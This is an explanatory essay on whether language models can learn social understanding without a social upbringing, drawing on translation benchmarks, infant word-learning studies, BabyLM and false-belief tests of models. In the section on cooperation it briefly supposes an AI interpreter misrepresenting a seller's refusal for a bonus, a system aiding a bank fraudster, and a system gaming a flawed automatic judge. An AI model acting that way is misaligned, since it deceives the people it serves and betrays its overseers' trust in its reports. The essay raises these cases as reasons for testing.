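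Neural networks took in more of the context. In the encoder-decoder systems of 2014, an encoder network turned the source sentence into a list of numbers, and a decoder network produced the translation from that list, one word at a time. A single list was too small for long sentences. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio solved this with attention, in which the encoder kept a list for every source word. Before producing each word of the translation, the decoder gave every source word a weight and used the weighted average of the lists. Training adjusted both networks, including the weighting, to make the human translator's next word more probable.

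In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It also uses attention among the source words, so the numbers for "pen" can depend on "box" and on which of the two is inside the other. Bar-Hillel had pointed out that a program that only notices "inkstand" near "pen" will choose *plume* in "The pen was in the inkstand" but will also choose it, wrongly, in "The inkstand was in the pen". A transformer can tell these sentences apart because it also represents word order.

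Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the Google researchers, gave a similar example: "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired." In French, "it" must be masculine if it refers to the animal and feminine if it refers to the street. The system chose the correct pronoun, and switched correctly when "wide" replaced "tired". No one had hand-coded the fact that streets don't get tired, but the system had learned enough of it from text to choose the right pronoun.

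General language models go further because they learn from far more than translations. Their training text includes encyclopedias, toy catalogues, parents' complaints about playpens, and many texts in more than one language. Bar-Hillel was right that translation takes knowledge of the world, and that a wide context helps only a reader who already has that knowledge. But he didn't foresee that a machine could get it from text people had written for other purposes. New texts are a better test of a model than his own sentence, because scholars have discussed that sentence for decades and the answer is in the training data.

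### How good translation is now

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds a yearly contest on newly collected texts. In most language pairs, human raters mark the errors in each translation and score it from 0 to 100. In 2024 the best system for each language nearly always scored between 90 and 100, according to *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025). The organisers then began to pick harder texts.

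Machines did well even on these. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human translations were in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model, was the best system overall. *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025) reports that dedicated translation engines such as DeepL and Google Translate scored below language models on every task. Fiction was the easiest kind of text, although Bar-Hillel had thought a novel demanded so much of its translator. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the organisers selected the hardest news, speech and social media texts but had too little fiction to choose from.

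People did better in 2026. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, analysed the published ratings and found that human translations made from scratch came first. Machine drafts corrected by people, the method Bar-Hillel had recommended, came second when the researchers averaged over whole documents but eighth, behind six automatic systems, when they averaged over passages. These ranks are rough because raters saw different texts for different systems.

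Comparisons on the same passages suggest that the remaining gap between machine and human translation is small. Kanojia and colleagues' entry, assembled from the output of seven models, scored 78.0, while human translators scored 83.7. The six strongest systems, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, beat that entry by about the same margin on a wider set of passages. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) describe their system, one of the six, in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*. Language models drafted a translation, refined it several times and then voted on the versions in pairs.

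Systems do worse when much of the meaning lies outside the text. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.6 on documents that were only text and 74.7 on those that came with a video or screenshot. Errors in the automatic transcripts of the videos probably account for part of that gap, so the gap doesn't measure how much a system loses by not having been present.

### Who is speaking to whom

Some languages require a translator to decide things that English leaves open. "Are you coming?" needs a formal or informal "you" in German, and Korean verb endings depend on the speaker's relationship to the listener. The right choice depends on their ages, jobs, how well they know each other and sometimes whether they have just quarrelled. In the 2025 contest, leading systems also still had trouble with grammatical gender in some languages.

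Irony can be easier to translate than it looks, because a translator can often leave it to the reader to recognize. "Lovely weather", said in a downpour, works word for word in many languages. A phrase is harder to translate when its use differs from what its words suggest. *LQM* (2026), which proposes a new way to classify translation errors, gives the example of the Arabic for "God willing", which can mean "hopefully", "maybe" or "even if", depending on the situation. Systems can also turn a polite request into an order while getting every fact right.

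Haznitrama and Oh (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, tested ten systems on 5,624 scenarios from film and television subtitles in Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean. They checked in turn whether each translation kept the literal meaning, kept the speaker's purpose and tone, and suited the relationship. Every system did best on literal meaning and worst on social fit. In one Indonesian scene, a speaker tells Zhiya that they can't change the past. Google Translate's Korean version conveyed the meaning but sounded cold when it should have sounded warm, and it met only two of 23 criteria. A standard automatic measure placed the same translation in its top quarter.

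The best system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met about 90% of all criteria, so it has considerable skill even on the social side. However, a language model did the scoring. Its judgments matched those of native speakers about 75% of the time, roughly as often as native speakers agreed with each other, and seem to have been too strict in three of the four languages.

Some of the failures occur because a system doesn't use knowledge it has. On a set of difficult scenarios, seven systems met 36% of the criteria when given only the sentence to translate, and 40% when also given a description of the situation. They met 49% when the instructions also asked for an analysis of the speaker's purpose and tone, and 51% when notes on the two cultures were added. The analysis step produced the largest gain, although it mainly told the systems what to consider. A human interpreter given only the sentence would also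 have to guess who was senior to whom.

Translation systems have therefore learned a lot about manners without growing up or living among people. This is a form of social understanding, though it is still weaker than their understanding of literal meaning.

### Does the comparison with cooperation hold?

Machine translation systems now translate fiction well, although Bar-Hillel thought a translator of novels should preferably have lived among the speakers. The systems needed far more text than a child ever hears, but they learned without social life. This weakens any argument that goes straight from how people learn a skill to what machines can't do. It doesn't show that text can teach every skill, since translation is an unusually favourable case in which both the task and the answer are text.

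A translation system also has **answers to imitate**, since people have left millions of examples over centuries of translating, and a translation can be compared with its source. Cooperation leaves records too, in letters, minutes, contracts and arguments over shared software, but they show only what happened. If a builder offered a discount after a delay and the client stayed, nobody can look up what the client would have done without the discount.

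Even that comparison is hard to automate. When Kanojia and colleagues used automatic scores to choose among translations, the scores were sometimes higher for fluent text in the wrong language, such as Russian in place of Kazakh. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automatic judge that ranked translations people wrote from scratch in the middle of the table, while human raters ranked them first. If developers rewarded a system for scoring well with such a judge, it could get worse at producing what readers want. This danger is greater for cooperation, where a good result may take months to appear. The lack of model answers therefore makes cooperative skill harder to teach and to check, but is no reason to think that text can't teach it.

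**A partner who responds** makes a bigger difference. The source text stays the same whatever the translator does, but a partner may take offence, change plans or start to exploit a weakness. A mistake can also affect more than the turn in which it occurs. One broken promise may end a partnership, whereas a translator who gets one sentence in 50 wrong still has 49 good ones. If a system makes a serious blunder in 1% of its turns, independently of one another, it has about a 60% chance of getting through 50 turns without one.

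But a well-meaning partner can also ask what you meant and let you correct it. In some of Haznitrama and Oh's tests, simulated users replied to each other through the translation system. Scores in these live conversations were close to those for fixed scripts, and higher where the two clearly differed. But the system was only passing messages between others, and neither user had a reason to mislead it, so the result is weak evidence of how a system would do when it has to negotiate for itself. The difference between relaying messages and negotiating is a good reason to test systems with real partners, and perhaps to train them with partners too.

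**Commitments over time** matter less to the question of upbringing. A translator has to keep names and tone consistent, and the systems already do this fairly well. In six-turn conversations, the better systems scored only one or two percentage points lower on the conversation as a whole than on its separate turns. Keeping a promise for a year is harder, and a system with no record of the promise can keep it only by luck. But developers can give a system memory without giving it an upbringing. Whether it then keeps a promise it remembers, when breaking it would benefit the system, depends on its motives.

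The analogy between translation and cooperation fails on motive. Translation contests give a system nothing to gain by translating badly. To test motive, they would need something like an interpreter who works for the buyer in a house sale and could earn a bonus by making the seller's firm refusal sound like a maybe. A system can also translate well while helping to harm someone, for example by turning a bank fraudster's call into flawless Polish, with just the courtesy a retired teacher expects from her bank. Translation shows that text can teach much of the knowledge that cooperation draws on, but it is no evidence either way about whether a system will use that knowledge for the other person's good.

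## Machines that learn language from as little as a child hears

Translation systems learn from far more text than any child hears. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, estimate that a child hears about 50 million words by age five, whereas developers train large language models on trillions. At that rate, a child would need 100,000 years to hear one trillion words. Children may manage with so little because other people talk with them, notice what they are looking at and answer them. If so, a machine without that company could compensate only with enormous amounts of text, if it could compensate at all.

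### Mandarin from a person, a television and a loudspeaker

Young babies can hear the differences between speech sounds in all languages, but between six and twelve months they lose much of this ability for foreign sounds. In *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy* (2003), Kuhl, Tsao and Liu tried to reverse this loss in American nine-month-olds. Sixteen babies had twelve 25-minute sessions over four weeks with native Mandarin speakers, who read to them, played with toys, called them by name and looked them in the eye. Sixteen others had the same kind of sessions in English.

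The researchers then played a Mandarin syllable over and over, sometimes switching to a similar one that English lacks. A baby who turned her head at the switch saw a mechanical toy start up. Her score was the average of how often she turned at a switch and how often she stayed still when there was none. Guessing gives 50%. The babies who had heard Mandarin averaged 65.7% and the others 56.7%. After five hours of Mandarin, the first group did roughly as well as babies in Taiwan who had heard it all their lives.

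In a second experiment, 32 other babies got the same speakers, books and toys on DVD, half of them with sound only.

| Sessions | Babies who finished | Mandarin syllables heard | Attention (1 to 5) | Better than the English group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live Mandarin | 10 | 33,000 | 3.5 | Yes |
| Live English | 11 | None | 3.6 | – |
| Mandarin video | 15 | 50,000 | 2.8 | No |
| Mandarin sound only | 13 | 50,000 | 1.5 | No |

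The babies who got recordings heard about 50% more speech than those who heard it live, but they learned nothing measurable from it. This may be partly because they paid less attention to a screen than to a person. But video held their attention much better than sound alone did, and they learned no more from it. A more serious weakness is that the researchers assigned babies at random only within each experiment, so the comparison between live and recorded speech is less reliable than the one between Mandarin and English. The groups were also small.

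Kuhl and her colleagues suggest that a live person motivates babies to learn, and that the person's gaze shows them what the words are about. They compare this with how birds learn to sing. White-crowned sparrows learn another species' song from a live bird but reject it when it comes from a tape. But young birds do learn from a recording if they can play it by pressing a key, so some control over the sound may matter as well as company.

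### Is it the answering that helps?

Two experiments suggest that well-timed replies help babies learn to communicate. In *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning* (2008), mothers of nine-month-olds spoke either in response to their babies' babbling or at unrelated moments. The babies who got well-timed replies quickly changed how they babbled. *Learning mechanisms influencing infants’ early socio-pragmatic abilities* tested a service that coached carers by phone, starting when their babies were about six months old. The carers began to reply more often to what their babies seemed to be communicating, and the babies began to communicate more.

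Video calls let researchers separate the effect of a speaker responding to a child from the effect of the speaker being in the room. In *Skype me! Socially Contingent Interactions Help Toddlers Learn Language*, Roseberry, Hirsh-Pasek and Golinkoff (2013) taught 36 toddlers new verbs in person, by video call or through a recording. The toddlers learned from both the live person and the video call, but not from the recording. Temple University's *Children learn best during real-time interaction, new study finds* names responsiveness as the key.

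A larger experiment, *Let's Chat* (Troseth, Strouse and colleagues, 2018), complicates this. A woman looked into a bucket and said "Here's a modi!" to 176 toddlers. They couldn't see into the bucket, but they could see another unfamiliar object in a clear bin, so they had to work out from her gaze which one she meant. She was either in the room or on a screen, and she either responded to the child or followed a fixed script. Children of 24 months learned the word only when she was in the room and responded to them. Children of 30 months also learned it when she was in the room but followed the script. Neither age group learned it from the screen, even when she responded. These toddlers had no experience of video calls and may not have expected a woman on television to be talking about their own world.

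A partner can also help without teaching anything. UConn Today's *Infants Are More Likely to Learn When With a Peer* (2018) describes an experiment in which babies watched Mandarin videos alone or with another baby. Those with company showed stronger signs of learning in their brain activity, although the other baby knew no Mandarin either. The researchers think company makes babies more alert. If so, the result gives little reason to train a computer with a partner, since a computer's attention doesn't wander.

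Children seem to need a live partner less as they grow. According to *Preschoolers Benefit Equally From Video Chat, Pseudo-Contingent Video, and Live Book Reading*, preschoolers benefited as much from a recorded reader who only seemed to respond to them as from a live one.

### Ten million words and a grammar test

In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, researchers train language models on about as much language as a child hears. Its two main tracks allow 10 million or 100 million words of text. Since 2025, a model may go through its text at most about ten times (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). Bazin and colleagues object that even this is generous, because a child hears each sentence once.

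The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The keys to the shed are rusty" and "The keys to the shed is rusty". A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words from the text on either side. It scores highest among the models Bazin and colleagues compared, which include the 2025 winners.

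| | Words of training text | Correct on BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, next-word prediction only | 100 million | 75% |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| Individual adults | | About 90% |
| Adults' pooled judgments | | 96% |

A model can therefore approach adult accuracy on this grammar test without interacting with anyone, after training on fewer words than a five-year-old has heard. Training on ten times as much text raises the score by only five points. Wilcox and co-authors (2025) conclude that models can form robust generalisations about language from the amount a person encounters, though they don't yet learn in ways that people plausibly could.

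Rarer constructions are much harder for these models. To turn "The boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, a child moves "can" to the front. A learner who simply moved the first auxiliary verb would produce "Is the boy who smiling can swim?" Models trained on transcripts of talk with children failed to follow the correct rule. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words did barely better than chance on questions, and it failed in much the same way with 50 million. The linguist Noam Chomsky has long argued that children avoid such mistakes because they are born with constraints on which grammars they consider. If he is right, children need less data than machines partly because of what they inherit, and the gap is weaker evidence about the effect of growing up among others. Bazin and colleagues think the BabyLM results neither refute his argument nor prove it.

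The content of the training text also matters less than one might expect. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored the same on BLiMP whether the text was conversation with children or Wikipedia, and other comparisons show no consistent advantage for speech. So if a parent's talk helps a child learn grammar, it probably does so through something a transcript leaves out, such as who is speaking, when, and about what.

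Social understanding also takes much more than grammar. Charpentier and colleagues describe a study in which Raha Askari and others tested whether small models notice when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation, for instance by saying something irrelevant or too little. Models trained on 100 million words did better than those trained on less, but much worse than children. These results don't show whether far larger models track what speakers believe.

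### One boy's head camera

Text leaves out what a child sees while people talk. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and three colleagues at New York University published a model in *Science* that learned from recordings of a single child, a boy in Australia. He wore a head camera for a few hours at a time between the ages of six and 25 months. The researchers took 600,000 still frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances from 61 hours of video, about 1% of his waking life.

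In their model, one network turns a frame into a list of numbers, and another turns an utterance into a list of the same length. Training, by a method called contrastive learning, makes the two lists more alike if the frame and the utterance come from the same moment, and less alike if they don't. Suppose a parent says "look at the ball" indoors, with a ball and a rug in view, and "throw the ball" in the garden. The rug appears in only one of these scenes, and also in many where nobody mentions a ball. The list for "ball" therefore ends up more like the lists for pictures of balls than those for pictures of rugs, even though nobody tells the model which object the word names.

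The researchers gave the model a word and four pictures from the boy's recordings and had it choose the picture that matched the word. It was right 62% of the time across 22 words, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 67%. With unfamiliar pictures of 64 kinds of object on a plain background, the boy's model was right only 35% of the time, so a lot of what it had learned was tied to his surroundings.

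These tests covered names for visible things. A still frame shows little of what "give" or "fall" means, and less of what "promise" means. The researchers also used written transcripts, so the model didn't have to find the words in a stream of sound, as a baby does. Vong and his colleague Brenden Lake later trained similar models on more than 500 hours of recordings from three children, transcribed by software. Models trained on each child's recordings again learned to match words with objects, so the first result is less likely to have been a fluke of one household.

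The model learned to connect some words with objects without ever pointing, babbling or asking for anything, so a learner can do this much without interacting with other people. But the recordings it learned from came from a boy who was interacting with his parents. He turned his head toward whatever interested him, and they often talked about what he was doing, so his social upbringing had already organised the data.

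### Giving the model a teacher

In 2025 BabyLM added a track in which a small "student" model could learn from a larger "teacher" model. The student could still receive at most 100 million words, including everything the teacher generated, and had no access to the teacher's internal workings.

In the organisers' example, a student model with the GPT-2 design read the beginning of a passage and wrote a continuation. Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, corrected the continuation for grammar, coherence and relevance. The student model then trained on the corrected text and learned to prefer the correction to its own attempt. The winning entry, by Jonas Mayer Martins and others, had a student model finish stories and used a teacher model's scores for readability, coherence and creativity as the reward.

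| Model (2025 results) | Human-likeness | Language tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 on plain text | 17.1 | 55.4 | 36.2 |
| GPT-2 with a correcting teacher | 20.4 | 54.1 | 37.3 |
| Winner of the interaction track | 20.8 | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Best GPT-BERT on plain text | 24.2 | 62.7 | 43.5 |

"Human-likeness" measures, among other things, whether the words a model predicts poorly are the ones that slow human readers down. Training with a teacher raised this score by about three points but slightly lowered the score on language tasks, for a net gain of about one point over training on plain text. GPT-BERT, which changes how a model learns from plain text, gained seven points. Charpentier and colleagues concede that interaction is not yet as effective as ordinary pretraining.

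Interactive training looks better when the test matches what the teacher taught. Martins and his co-authors report that a million words of input during interactive training improved the student's storytelling as much as 410 million words of ordinary prediction. Another entry described by Charpentier and colleagues used a teacher's demonstrations to make a small model's replies more grammatical and more relevant to what the other speaker had just said. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025), models trained only on dialogue did poorly on most standard tests but were good at recognising which reply belonged in a conversation. Rewarding more communicative replies sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

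These experiments are a weak test of what parents do. The teacher and student models share no toys, meals or plans, and the student has no goals that better sentences would help it achieve. The word limit also makes interaction look more effective than it is, because the teacher was trained on trillions of words and could pass on some of what it learned in a few corrections. A human parent also knows far more than a baby, but didn't need a trillion words to learn it. In 2026 BabyLM dropped its separate interaction track and allowed interaction in the main tracks.

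### Necessary, or only cheaper?

Some researchers think better teachers would not give text models what they lack. Dubova (2022) argues in *Building Human-Like Communicative Intelligence* that people learn what words mean by acting, choosing what to explore and getting responses that adapt to them. Her examples of failures without this include GPT-3 suggesting sawing a door in half to get a table into a room. In *Less is More*, Cohen, Hinaut and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that curiosity and responsive company drive infants' discovery of meaning, and that current AI largely lacks both. But later models, whose knowledge still comes mostly from text, handle problems like the table easily, so such mistakes were poor evidence of what a learner without a body or company could never understand.

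The reply is that interaction only makes learning faster. Suppose a child hears "modi" in a room with eight objects, and each of the seven wrong ones has a 50% chance of being there each later time someone uses the word. If she only watches and listens, she can rule out about half of the remaining wrong objects each time. After seven more occasions, she has about a 95% chance of having only the right one left. A child who can hold something up and ask may need just one occasion. Both children learn the same word, and a machine that can read all day has time for the slower method.

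In other cases, more listening doesn't help. If the modi is always in the same box, a child can't tell from hearing the word whether "modi" means the box or the thing inside it. She will find out if she takes the thing out and asks, and so will her brother if he is watching. A language model is in the brother's position, since its training text records an enormous number of other people's questions, mistakes and corrections. It may not need to ask a question itself if people have already asked it and written down what they learned.

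A child may learn a word by listening and still not use it to answer someone. In *Can We Dissociate Contingency Learning from Social Learning in Word Acquisition* (Bannard and Tomasello, 2012), two-year-olds met new words either while interacting with someone or in a non-social setting. When the experimenter asked them to point to the right object, they succeeded only with the words from the interaction. But they looked at the right object in both cases, so they had apparently learned the connection either way. The experiment doesn't show whether they had a different kind of knowledge of the words from the non-social setting or were just less confident about them.

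A model can't learn from old records the answers to questions nobody has asked yet, including most facts about its current partner. If a colleague says a report will be ready "soon", the model can't tell from a million other people's uses of the word whether she means this afternoon or next week. It has to ask her, or remember what happened last time. However much it has read, it needs to interact with her while they work together, and growing up among other people wouldn't have taught it what she means.

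## Language models and tests of belief

A model has to recognize that a colleague knows something it doesn't before it can sensibly ask her what she means by "soon". False-belief tests measure this part of social understanding. The four Nicaraguan homesigners who took such tests had lived among other people but had almost no conversation, and they failed. Language models are trained on text that includes conversation but haven't lived among people, so if conversation is enough to teach a learner about false beliefs, the models should have learned about them from text.

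### A transparent bag of popcorn

The psychologist Michal Kosinski reported in 2024 that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, solved about as many false-belief tasks as six-year-old children do. According to Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, he had an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write 40 new tasks, so that models couldn't have memorised the answers.

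The cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman had already tested GPT-3.5, an older model, on slightly altered versions of such tasks in 2023. In one standard task, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often passed the original tasks but failed altered versions like this one.

Pi and colleagues replied in 2025 that many of these mistakes came from misunderstanding transparent bags rather than beliefs. Many of the errors disappeared when they spelled out what a person can see through such a bag. This only partly defends the models, because knowing what another person sees is also part of social understanding, and the homesigners found that part easy. GPT-3.5 showed nearly the opposite pattern. It could complete a familiar story about a person with a mistaken belief but still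 fail to recognise what she could plainly see.

### Forty-one models and 192 stories

The early dispute was about a few models that outsiders couldn't examine. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open-weight models in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained network, so anyone can run it and read its probabilities.

In one story, David puts some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. The story ends "David thinks the wine is in the", and the model has to supply the next word. The right answer is the garage, because David didn't see the wine being moved. In a matching version he watches Marta move it, so the right answer is the fridge. The versions also differ in whether the last sentence describes a thought or an action, such as looking for the wine, and in which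 place the story mentions first and which it mentions last. Twelve stories in 16 versions each make 192 passages. A model that always named the original place, or always the last place mentioned, would get half of them right.

For each passage, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the two places. If it gives "garage" a probability of 6% and "fridge" 2%, the ratio is 3, and its natural logarithm, the log odds, is about 1.1. The log odds are positive when the model favours the original place and negative when it favours the new one. A model is sensitive to what David knows if its log odds are reliably lower when he saw the wine being moved than when he didn't.

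Fourteen of the 41 models were sensitive in this way. The best were versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which chose the right place in 74.5% of passages. The average for all 41 was 56.4%, not far above guessing. In an earlier experiment, 613 people each completed one of the same passages, and 82.7% of their answers were right.

Scores rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. But seven bigger models that the team tested separately, several with about 70 billion parameters, scored between 57.8% and 73.4%, so size doesn't guarantee a better result. All of these models are small or mid-sized, and most date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the best AI systems. The models are useful because researchers know their size and how much text they learned from.

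### Can text statistics account for people's answers?

Trott and colleagues also asked whether people might do the task using the same patterns that a model finds in text. If so, a model's log odds for a passage should predict people's answers to it, and knowing whether David saw the wine being moved should not improve the prediction.

For each model, the researchers predicted the 613 human answers from the model's log odds, the wording of the last sentence and the order in which the story mentioned the two places. Adding what the character knew made the predictions much better for all 41 models, so people responded to the character's knowledge in a way that no model's probabilities captured.

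This is weaker evidence about human minds than it may seem, because a model measures the patterns in text only roughly. The best model's log odds explained 26% of the variation between passages in how people answered. With such a rough measure, David's knowledge would improve the predictions even if people used only text patterns. A much stronger model might pass the test by getting nearly every passage right, since its log odds would then carry the same information as David's knowledge. That wouldn't show that people learn about beliefs from text either, because people and the model could reach the same answers in different ways.

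Trott and colleagues mention experience of the physical world, social interaction and inborn constraints as possible answers to what people have that the models lack, but they don't claim to know the answer. A social upbringing is therefore one of several possibilities, and their experiment can't distinguish between them.

### What the word "thinks" does

People's answers did fit the text patterns in one way. Both people and models named the original place more often when the last sentence was about where David *thinks* the wine is than when it was about where he looks for it. The size of this effect in people was close to the middle of the range for models. A likely reason is that speakers tend to say "David thinks it's in the garage" when they doubt it or know better, and "David knows" when they agree with him. A learner could pick up from usage alone that "thinks" hints at a mistake.

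The hint can affect a model's answer more than the story does. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) gave the same 192 passages to 17 open-weight models. Larger models did better when the character was mistaken and worse when he wasn't. The table gives the results for four sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of pretraining. The last row is the average of the other four.

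| Correct answers (%) | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken, "thinks" | 29 | 56 | 94 | 98 |
| Mistaken, "goes to get" | 25 | 4 | 54 | 83 |
| Not mistaken, "thinks" | 75 | 69 | 19 | 35 |
| Not mistaken, "goes to get" | 77 | 100 | 90 | 75 |
| All passages | 52 | 57 | 64 | 73 |

With the word "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model almost always named the original place when the character was mistaken, but it also did so in 81% of the stories in which the character had watched the move. Most of its success on false belief therefore came from the word, which a test using only mistaken characters would not have shown.

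The bottom row is more encouraging. Because each passage has only two possible answers, a model that merely leaned further toward the original place would gain on mistaken characters exactly what it lost on the others, and its average would stay at 50%. The average instead rose from 52% to 73%. The larger models did lean more toward the original place, but they also got better at telling the two kinds of story apart. (Trott and colleagues got a higher score from the 13-billion model, perhaps because the two teams calculated the probability of a word differently.)

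Kouwenhoven and colleagues changed the model's internal activity, a technique called steering, to check that the wording itself was driving the answers. Each layer of a model's network turns the text it processes into a long list of numbers. The researchers took pairs of passages that differed only in the last sentence, which used "thinks" in one and "goes to get" in the other, and subtracted one list from the other. They call the average difference a "think vector". They then added this vector to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model processed a new story. They computed each vector from the 11 other stories, so it couldn't contain the answer.

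Kouwenhoven and colleagues tried this on a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. Adding the vector to "goes to get" passages made the model more accurate when the character was mistaken and less accurate when he wasn't, just as the word "thinks" did. Subtracting it from "thinks" passages had the opposite effects. This is better evidence than a correlation, because changing the model's activity changed its answers. But "thinks the keys are in the" differs from "goes to get the keys from the" in more than the word "thinks", so the vector may carry other differences too. They also tested only these two phrasings and steered only one model.

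Sentences about what people think may help children understand false belief, as de Villiers and de Villiers argue, but in the models these sentences often work as a shortcut. Children may take the same shortcut, though they also meet people who think something and turn out to be right.

### How much text it takes

The makers of OLMo 2 publish its training text and copies of the model saved at many points during training. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched that text for the 192 passages and found none, so the model can't have memorised them. They then used the saved copies to see when each ability appeared.

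The model soon passed 80% on BLiMP, the grammar test that the BabyLM contest uses, and stayed above that level. It took much longer to do better than chance on false-belief tests, and its scores on them went up and down. The paper is inconsistent about how much longer it took. It puts the two points at 0.05% and 12.5% of the training text, a factor of 250, but describes the gap as about 25 times. Its appendix gives 25 billion and 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), a factor of 12.

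Even the smallest of these gaps is large, and 300 billion tokens is thousands of times what a child hears by the age of five, when many children already pass. The BabyLM models learned much of grammar from about as much language as a child hears, but that amount is apparently not enough for a model to pass tests of belief. The gap could reflect either what children get from being around other people or what they are born with.

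### Post-training as a pressure to cooperate

Max van Duijn and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that post-training has something in common with the pressures of social life. People who make themselves understood and try to understand others are rewarded for it, and those who don't may be left out. Developers likewise reward a model for helpful replies and penalise it for missing what the user wanted. If this taught models to take another person's point of view, post-training would teach them some of what people learn by growing up among others.

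Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested the idea by comparing models that had only pretraining with models further trained to follow instructions or to reason through problems step by step. Both kinds of further training improved scores overall. Instruction training also helped where models were weakest, which was when a character was mistaken and the wording didn't include "thinks", a word that gives the answer away. Reasoning training made that weakness worse and also lowered scores when characters weren't mistaken.

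Results for individual versions of OLMo 2 were similar. Training on sample answers, and on pairs of better and worse answers, improved the smaller models' answers about mistaken characters. For characters who weren't mistaken, the training either had no effect or made answers worse, and the decline was largest in the 32-billion-parameter model. This looks more like a stronger tendency to answer with the original location than better perspective-taking.

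The poor result for reasoning models deserves little weight because the researchers scored the probability of the next word, which gave models trained to work through a problem before answering no chance to do so. The modest gain from instruction training is better evidence for the parallel, but it concerns only understanding. Post-training could make a model much more willing to help people without improving its grasp of what they believe, and this test wouldn't detect that change.

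### Knowing that Mary doesn't know

A person who can state what someone believes may still fail to use that knowledge. In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tested language models for this gap with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a tube of crisps has gone mouldy inside, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. The researchers asked the models whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and, after telling them that she paid, whether that was reasonable. They kept only stories that three human checkers had all judged valid. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on each question.

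| Correct answers (%) | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 | 50 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98 | 67 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 99 | 64 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97 | 74 | 66 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 84 | 60 |

Every model in the table correctly answered that Mary was unaware. Yet most did much worse at predicting her behaviour, and three scored below chance at judging it. More often than not, those three found her at fault for ignoring something she couldn't have seen. In another story, a woman carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and her neighbour sees her. When told to think step by step, GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would keep a safe distance because of the snake.

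These models apparently had the knowledge but didn't apply it. When the researchers reminded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer to the first question, its score rose from 67% to 97% on behaviour and from 25% to 84% on judgement. GPT-4o also improved a good deal, but still judged behaviour correctly only 42% of the time. Translation systems likewise needed a reminder to apply their knowledge.

The models may also have misinterpreted the questions. A story that opens with mould seems to be about mould, and a reader might take "reasonable" to mean "a good idea". Westra's point about children who misread the test could apply here. But Gu and colleagues report that people answer the three kinds of question more consistently than the models do, so people seem to read them as intended.

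### Acting on what a partner knows

Predicting Mary's next move only requires a model to answer a question, whereas *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) required models to act. Two or more agents, each run by a language model, share a simulated house and have to leave certain objects in certain places. Each agent can enter only some of the rooms, knows things that the others don't, and can send only a few messages. To succeed, they have to work out who needs to know what. The researchers first checked that agents could complete each task when every agent knew everything, so failures shouldn't be due to trouble handling the objects. Afterwards they asked each agent what another one knew.

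On the hard half of the tasks, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts, although they correctly answered an average of 45% of the questions about what others knew. Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In one, the only agent who knew which table to use used its first message trying to reach a partner it couldn't contact, then sent irrelevant information to the partner it could.

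The contrast between 0% and 45% overstates the gap, because the 0% figure requires three successes in a row while the 45% figure is for single attempts. In single attempts, the models completed about 5% of the hard tasks. That figure may also be low because of how the researchers created those tasks. They gave a task-writing program examples, most of which were tasks where models had failed to *act* correctly. On the standard tasks there was no general gap. Gemini Pro completed 39% of them and answered 28% of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 completed 13% and answered 34%. The experiment shows that coordination under these constraints is hard for these models, but it is much weaker evidence that they can identify what their partners believe and can't use that information.

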